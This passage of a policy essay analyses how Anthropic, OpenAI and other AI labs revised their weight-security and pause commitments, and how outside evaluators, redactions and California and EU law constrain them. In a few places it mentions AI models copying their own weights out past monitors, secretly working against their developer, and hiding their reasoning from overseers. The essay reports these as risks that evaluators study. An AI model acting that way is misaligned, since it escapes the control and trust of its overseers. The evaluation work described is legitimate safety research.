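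The timing raised a suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it. Under the policy, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed it. *Activating ASL3 protections* says Anthropic "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under that standard. If its defences already met the broader version, Anthropic had little need to narrow the requirement a week before the launch. If they did not, it may have been in breach for a short time before the change. However, the policy allowed temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, which Anthropic may have used. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

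Critics and defenders of Anthropic have also disagreed about whether the exclusion for insiders covers staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run its models. If "insider" means only Anthropic's employees and contractors, Anthropic would still have to protect the weights from a disloyal executive at one of those companies, who might control the machines that hold them. On a broader reading, the standard would not require Anthropic to protect the weights from a large group of people outside the company.

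### Dropping the promise to pause

As a last resort, Anthropic's previous policy required it to delete the weights of a dangerous model that it could not protect even with temporary measures, and to pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

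Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

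The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop a thief from stealing a similar model elsewhere, as the earlier discussion of SL5 showed. But competition was foreseeable. Anthropic already had several well-funded rivals in 2023, when it promised to arrange its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. A promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing is expensive, which is most likely when competitors are close behind.

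In its new policy, Anthropic promises less weight security than it recommends. For AI that could help an expert team create weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it again recommends security near SL4 but promises only to fund and complete ambitious security research projects and to better monitor its own staff and systems. Anthropic is candid in publishing a standard and admitting that it may not meet it. Still, it could follow its policy fully while protecting its weights less well than it thinks such models require.

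### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

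These conditions don't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most. In such a race, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead, and it can't easily find out whether every rival has contained the risk. The promise therefore applies mainly when keeping it would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position. In terms of the earlier test of costly signals, a commercial company could make the same promise without giving up much.

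Anthropic strengthened other promises. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must be approved by both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its external reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It paused some training that summer and delayed its next model in November, although its policy no longer included a general promise to pause or delay.

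Anthropic weakened one of the new checks within five months. In February it had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, and it expected them to object if the public version left out too much. In July it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, less than 4% of its workforce at the end of September. Limiting access has a good security reason, since a complete report describes weaknesses that a thief could use, but a smaller group of readers is less likely to include someone willing to object. At the same time, Anthropic began requiring public reports to show where it had removed material, which helps outsiders see how much is missing.

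### Other companies' escape clauses

Anthropic's rivals have reserved similar freedom. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for different levels of dangerous capability, in December 2023. In the April 2025 version, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This clause is stricter than the footnote Anthropic had at the time, but OpenAI would still decide whether it had met the conditions.

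Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made its adoption of the recommended measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is easier to justify for security than for other safeguards, because thieves can target a less secure company instead, but it also gives every company a reason to wait. If each company makes its expensive defences conditional on the others, they can all keep their promises without building those defences.

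Meta included a comparison with rivals in its definition of danger. In its framework, also from February 2025, a model poses a critical risk only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor's published model already enabled the same attack, Meta could conclude that its own model did not pose a critical risk. The strictest rules would then not apply, so Meta would not need an exemption from them. In 2023, Anthropic had refused to make this kind of comparison.

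xAI provides the plainest example of a missed commitment. It signed a set of safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and published a draft framework in February 2025, saying that a revised version would follow within three months. It published the final version in August, about three months late. A missed publication date need not mean that the weights were less secure, but xAI had chosen the deadline itself, and meeting it required little more than finishing a document.

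The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety in general, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-source developers, and a company that publishes its weights will do badly on any measure of keeping them secret. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, a retreat unrelated to weights.

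### Breaking a promise and revising it

A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what its current policy requires, and revises one if it changes the policy first, says so and gives its reasons. California's SB 53 makes this a legal distinction. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published under that law, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

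On this test, xAI broke its promise about timing, and Anthropic broke its commitments in small ways during its first year, which it disclosed. Anthropic later dropped its pause commitment through an open revision, before the commitment had required it to stop while rivals carried on. The insider exclusion is harder to classify because Anthropic published it before releasing Opus 4, as its rules required, but only Anthropic knows whether the broader standard already applied to the finished model.

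An open revision is more honest than a secret breach, because people who relied on the promise can adjust, but it may not protect them any better. Suppose a company makes ten promises, nine cheap to keep and one expensive, and withdraws the expensive one shortly before it comes due. The company can truthfully say that it has never broken a promise, but that record gives no reason to expect it to keep the next expensive one, such as a promise of strong weight security.

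### Learning, competition or bad faith

If a company revises its policy because it has learned something, some revisions should make the policy stricter, and the company should point to experience to explain them all. Several of Anthropic's changes fit this description, including the longer interval between tests and the extra powers for the trust. Anthropic also wrote the first version of the policy before anyone had much practice testing for dangerous capabilities, so some details were bound to be wrong.

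Competitive pressure should mostly loosen the expensive parts of a policy, as rivals catch up or a deadline approaches. The February 2026 rewrite fits this explanation best, and Anthropic said as much. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). This is only one former employee's account, but it is first-hand. The insider exclusion fits either explanation. Anthropic may have realised that its original standard was unnecessarily broad for Opus 4, although the timing was very convenient for the company.

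The evidence of bad faith is weaker. Anthropic keeps every old version of its policy online, with marked-up copies for critics to study, which a company that meant to deceive people would be unlikely to do. But it also called a significant exclusion "minor" and left the removal of the ASL-4 promise out of its main version history. Comparing the policies themselves is therefore a more reliable way to see what has changed than reading the company's summaries.

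A company that makes a security promise sincerely but abandons it whenever rivals get close will drop the same expensive safeguards as a company that made the promise in bad faith. The difference between the two therefore matters less than it seems to someone deciding whether to trust the promise. Sincerity matters more for how a company acts when competitors aren't pressing it, and for whether it admits that it has dropped a safeguard.

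### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute all signed. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

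Anthropic had already published its defence on both points, in the February policy's collective-action argument and in Amodei's case for staying at the frontier. In October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay, so the training delay Amodei announced on 30 November was not a reply to the statement.

The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise it had once presented as central to its policy. Whether this makes the company unsafe depends on what would have happened if it had kept the promise, and on whether its presence at the frontier makes other companies more careful or only speeds up the race. The number of signatures is weak evidence on either question, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they probably signed for different reasons. The statement also has little bearing on how well Anthropic guards its weights.

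Anthropic's deadlines will be a more direct test. The company has promised to publicly grade its progress towards its security goals, and to try not to make goals easier just because it has missed them. It is due to complete a broad hardening of its defences by 1 July 2027. If Anthropic expects to miss that date, it can say so months in advance and explain what it will do with its most dangerous models in the meantime, or it can change the goal just before the deadline.

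## What outside inspection can and cannot settle

An outside assessor can test an AI company's defences without knowing why the company built them. If skilled hackers try to copy the weights and fail, that is evidence that the defences work against such attackers. Inspection therefore avoids much of the guesswork about motives. But motives still matter, because the company usually chooses the inspector and has a say in what the public reads afterwards.

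### What a security assessment checks

An assessor begins with the company's own claims, such as which attackers it means to stop and which machines hold the weights, and checks whether the promised controls exist. If the company says 50 people can read the weights, the assessor can check that number against the list of accounts on the servers. The assessor then tests whether the controls work, for instance by sending a very large file out of the network and timing how long the security team takes to notice. Finally, a red team of friendly hackers looks for ways to reach the weights that the company has not thought of.

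A red team should have roughly the time and money of the attackers it imitates. That is feasible at SL3, where RAND assumes an operation costs up to $1 million. Nobody is likely to hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate a top-priority state operation, so any rating at SL5 would depend heavily on experts' judgement of the design.

Testing a sample of controls can miss a small number of gaps. Suppose an assessor tests a random 30 of the 262 controls on RAND's SL3 list. If the company has neglected 26, there is only about a 4% chance that all 30 will pass. If it has neglected three, the chance is 69%, even though a thief may need only one gap.

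The field has no settled method for such audits. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked developing auditing protocols seventh in importance among possible improvements to AI security. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from this recommendation. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Without a common method, two assessors could both rate a company "slightly below SL3" after doing very different amounts of work. The press reports of December's ratings did not describe the tests used.

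METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has attacked some defences at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In work published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Such monitoring is one defence against a model that tries to copy its own weights to outside machines. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both companies. They attacked different systems, so the exercises don't show which company is more secure, but they revealed weaknesses without anyone having to judge either company's sincerity.

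### What the public can safely read

A company can truthfully say that publishing a full security audit would help thieves. That is a good reason to withhold some of the results, but not all of them.

| Result | Value to the public | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the defences should stop, with any exclusions | High: shows whether the protection matches the danger | Low |
| How many people can read the weights | High: gives a rough idea of the risk from insiders | Low |
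| Overall rating, with the assessor's name, methods and date | High | Moderate: points to the easiest company to rob |
| Serious flaws that the company has repaired | Moderate: shows whether the tests find real problems | Low, unless other companies still have the same flaw |
| Flaws not yet repaired, alarm settings, names of staff with access | Low, if the public has the rating | Very high |

The ratings in this table are judgements, but they suggest a reasonable compromise. An assessor could give the full report to the company and a government agency, and publish everything except the information in the last row. Anthropic's August report, which blacked out caveats on security controls, withheld more than that. An assessor could have said whether the hidden caveats were serious.

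Outside assessors must also protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. A nonprofit that holds unpublished information from several leading companies is an attractive target, so the companies' reluctance to share is at least partly justified.

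An outside evaluator can inspect a model without being able to copy its weights, by sending it questions or running tests on the company's own machines. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can remember them and take them away.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR handled secrets of this kind when it studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined data on training, computing and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times that rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, with great uncertainty. Anthropic recommends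 protection near SL4 for AI that can automate the work of large research teams, so faster progress leaves less time to secure the weights to that level.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that METR could still tell readers how much access it had and whether a finding depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

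Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the acceleration were "commercially sensitive" and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Commercial and safety motives both led to secrecy here, as they did with the weights. But government officials who read the evidence in confidence would have no competing model to speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the full report. If Anthropic resisted sharing it even under strict confidentiality, fear of helping competitors would be a less convincing explanation for the secrecy.

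Outsiders who see the hidden text can at least judge whether a company had good reason to hide it. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and found the redactions "justified on balance". That finding applied to a different document, so it doesn't show that the much heavier redactions of November 2026 were justified.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic admitted the gaps in its security in the same report, so its candour about that weakness did not mean the rest of the report was equally candid.

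The finding doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A company about to sell shares might have wanted to boast about its speed, but it might also have wanted to avoid alarming regulators. However, METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. After two critical reviews, readers have good reason to wait for an outside check before accepting Anthropic's account of how fast its research is accelerating. They also know about the problems because Anthropic let METR review its work, and they have no comparable review of most of its competitors.

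### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

Companies can also withhold research that would make other companies' models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, uses the term *safety hoarding* for delaying or suppressing such work for commercial gain. A company might want customers to think that only its models are safe, or it might hope to meet a future regulation before its competitors can. It might also hide a safeguard that works but costs too much, because publishing it would invite questions about why the company wasn't using it.

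The post presents these motives as possibilities and suggests that more ordinary reasons may explain most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team may not have. Publishing some findings would help people bypass safeguards or build more capable models. Published descriptions of AI misbehaviour might also end up in the training data of later systems and encourage the same behaviour.

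The evidence about individual companies is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it published most of its work relevant to existential risk, while Steven Adler recalled resistance to research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers said it had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look bad beside competitors' models. An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Most of these are individual recollections, so they can't show how often companies withhold research.

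Self-driving cars provide a clearer precedent. In a 2025 study that the post describes, people in the industry told researchers that companies kept crash data private partly because knowledge about safety gave them a competitive advantage. AI companies could keep their methods for securing weights private for the same reason. If a company invented a cheap way to let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, its decision about whether to share the design would be useful evidence of its motives. A well-made design would help other companies prevent theft and would be of little use to thieves, so a company that kept it secret to win government contracts could not easily justify that on security grounds.

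### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators working at Anthropic could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

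The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more generous than the earlier negotiations had suggested. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its own examiner.

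OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, whose contracts give them narrower tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the contracts in detail.

| Evaluator | Task | Right to publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified |
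| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, over four months | Two reports, with methods and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Findings on models available to the public | Results for models that only OpenAI uses |
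| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | General lessons as the work proceeds | Confidential information; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Anthropic gave up the power to block METR's reports, but it needs time to check them for material to redact, and a long check could also delay publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers should allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

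Anthropic gives its best terms only to METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give new evaluators more freedom as it gets to know them. That is understandable for security reasons, but it also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable.

OpenAI's rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may speak to the team. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read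 OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these terms fall well short of that, which is hard to dispute. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was less extensive than METR had proposed. Still, four outside teams with access to unreleased models or training data will learn much more than the public could.

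None of the four OpenAI projects audits weight security or checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR's broader task at Anthropic could include security practices, but six people will struggle to cover a company with more than 5,000 employees, and METR is also studying other risks. Favourable findings on alignment at either company would give almost no evidence about whether a spy could steal the weights.

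Evaluators also depend on the companies for access and information, which can put pressure on them even without the threat of a lawsuit or a lost fee. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it uses free model access provided by the companies. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of records only after they pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

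A company can affect what the public learns from a study by withdrawing from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that participants in its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could withdraw without the public finding out. Suppose ten companies had joined a study like this and the six with the worst results had withdrawn. Readers would see four fairly good results and conclude that the industry was safer than it was. This may not have happened in METR's pilot, but the terms allowed it.

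UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House accord in September 2026 that called for independent evaluations. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not say who should carry out the evaluations or what the evaluators could publish. Signatories can therefore set terms as narrow as they like and still claim to have complied.

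### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators get much of their information from employees, who may be afraid to talk if they cannot tell which conversations break the rules. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team was looking for the source of a leak about its models' design. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that the company's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, who had worked on METR's investigation. The investigators examined the researchers'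 phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it generally kept individual employment matters private.

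The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

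Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company had a legitimate reason to investigate, because a design is an algorithmic secret that could help competitors or a foreign state. But the design was also a safety issue. The three researchers had been warning that new designs could make it impossible to read a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. A rule that protects the secret can therefore stop an evaluator from hearing about the danger. Anthropic doesn't let METR see model architecture, so it could face the same problem.

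Mowshowitz thought the dismissals would discourage employees from speaking, whatever OpenAI's reasons. In thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, he also recalled Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI had fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. Together, the two cases give reason to suspect, but do not prove, that OpenAI punishes people for raising such concerns. The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing such rules would take little effort and could reduce the suspicion without revealing anything about the three.

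### What California and European law require

Laws can give inspectors powers that don't depend on a company's invitation, and can require the company to keep its security promises when it would prefer to break them.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection and does not require an outside audit. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

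SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for some statements made in good faith. This gives a company's security claims more weight than they had as voluntary promises. But a company must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the company having to report the theft.

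The law protects employees who assess such risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside their company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who wanted legal protection would be safer reporting to the attorney general than to an evaluator.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it. A July 2025 code of practice explains how they can comply. A company that follows the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders, and put suitable protections in place. But Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by insiders who can get access to systems that process weights, so a regulator could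 ask Anthropic what other protection it has against them.

The code also affects the test of how companies treat old models. Companies must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, even after the model stops earning money. But the duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, so it will lapse for many old models as open ones improve. Companies must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, including theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt.

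Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties in the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The AI Office can read a company's documents in confidence, including security details that would be too dangerous to publish. The public then has to trust the regulator, which doesn't sell models but may have too few experts.

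Amodei called in November for American legislation that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. If such a law set the evaluators' access and their right to publish, the companies could no longer negotiate those terms. His support for such a law is easier to test than his general support for regulation, because when Congress writes the text, Anthropic will have to say which powers it would accept.

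### Penalties and liability

Legal penalties can make a company pay for some of the damage that would otherwise fall on other people. In the earlier worked example, a company that would lose $10 billion from a theft spent $190 million on security, while the public would have wanted it to spend $1,990 million. The table shows how much the company would spend if a theft also brought a legal cost.

| Legal cost after a theft | Company's best spending on security |
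|---|---|
| None | $190 million |
| $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation | $190.01 million |
| $2.4 billion, a fine of 3% of $81 billion in sales | $213 million |
| $90 billion in compensation to victims | $622 million |

The third row applies the AI Act's maximum percentage fine for developers of general-purpose models to Anthropic's rate of sales in October. A real fine would be smaller, because the law uses the previous year's turnover. Even with the larger figure, none of these costs closes the gap.

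Fining a company for poor security before a theft happens would be more effective. Spending the extra $1.8 billion would save the company $180 million in expected losses, so the net cost is $1.62 billion. If the fine were $2.4 billion, the company would do better to pay for the security if it thought its chance of being caught was more than about two-thirds. Regular audits could make detection that likely, but waiting for a leak or a whistleblower probably would not.

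California is testing whether older laws can punish unsafe development. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four evaluators, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI lab had. No court has ruled on the claims.

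IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total, which would not change OpenAI's behaviour. If it instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, they would owe far more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices under a court order, either of which could cost it much more.

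Suing over stolen weights would be harder. OpenAI's agents left records that investigators could trace to the company, whereas a thief would run a stolen model on private machines. The victims of a cyberattack might never learn that the attacker had used a stolen model, or whose it was. A company that expected to escape most claims would count only a small part of the damage when it set its security budget, even if the law made it liable for all of it.
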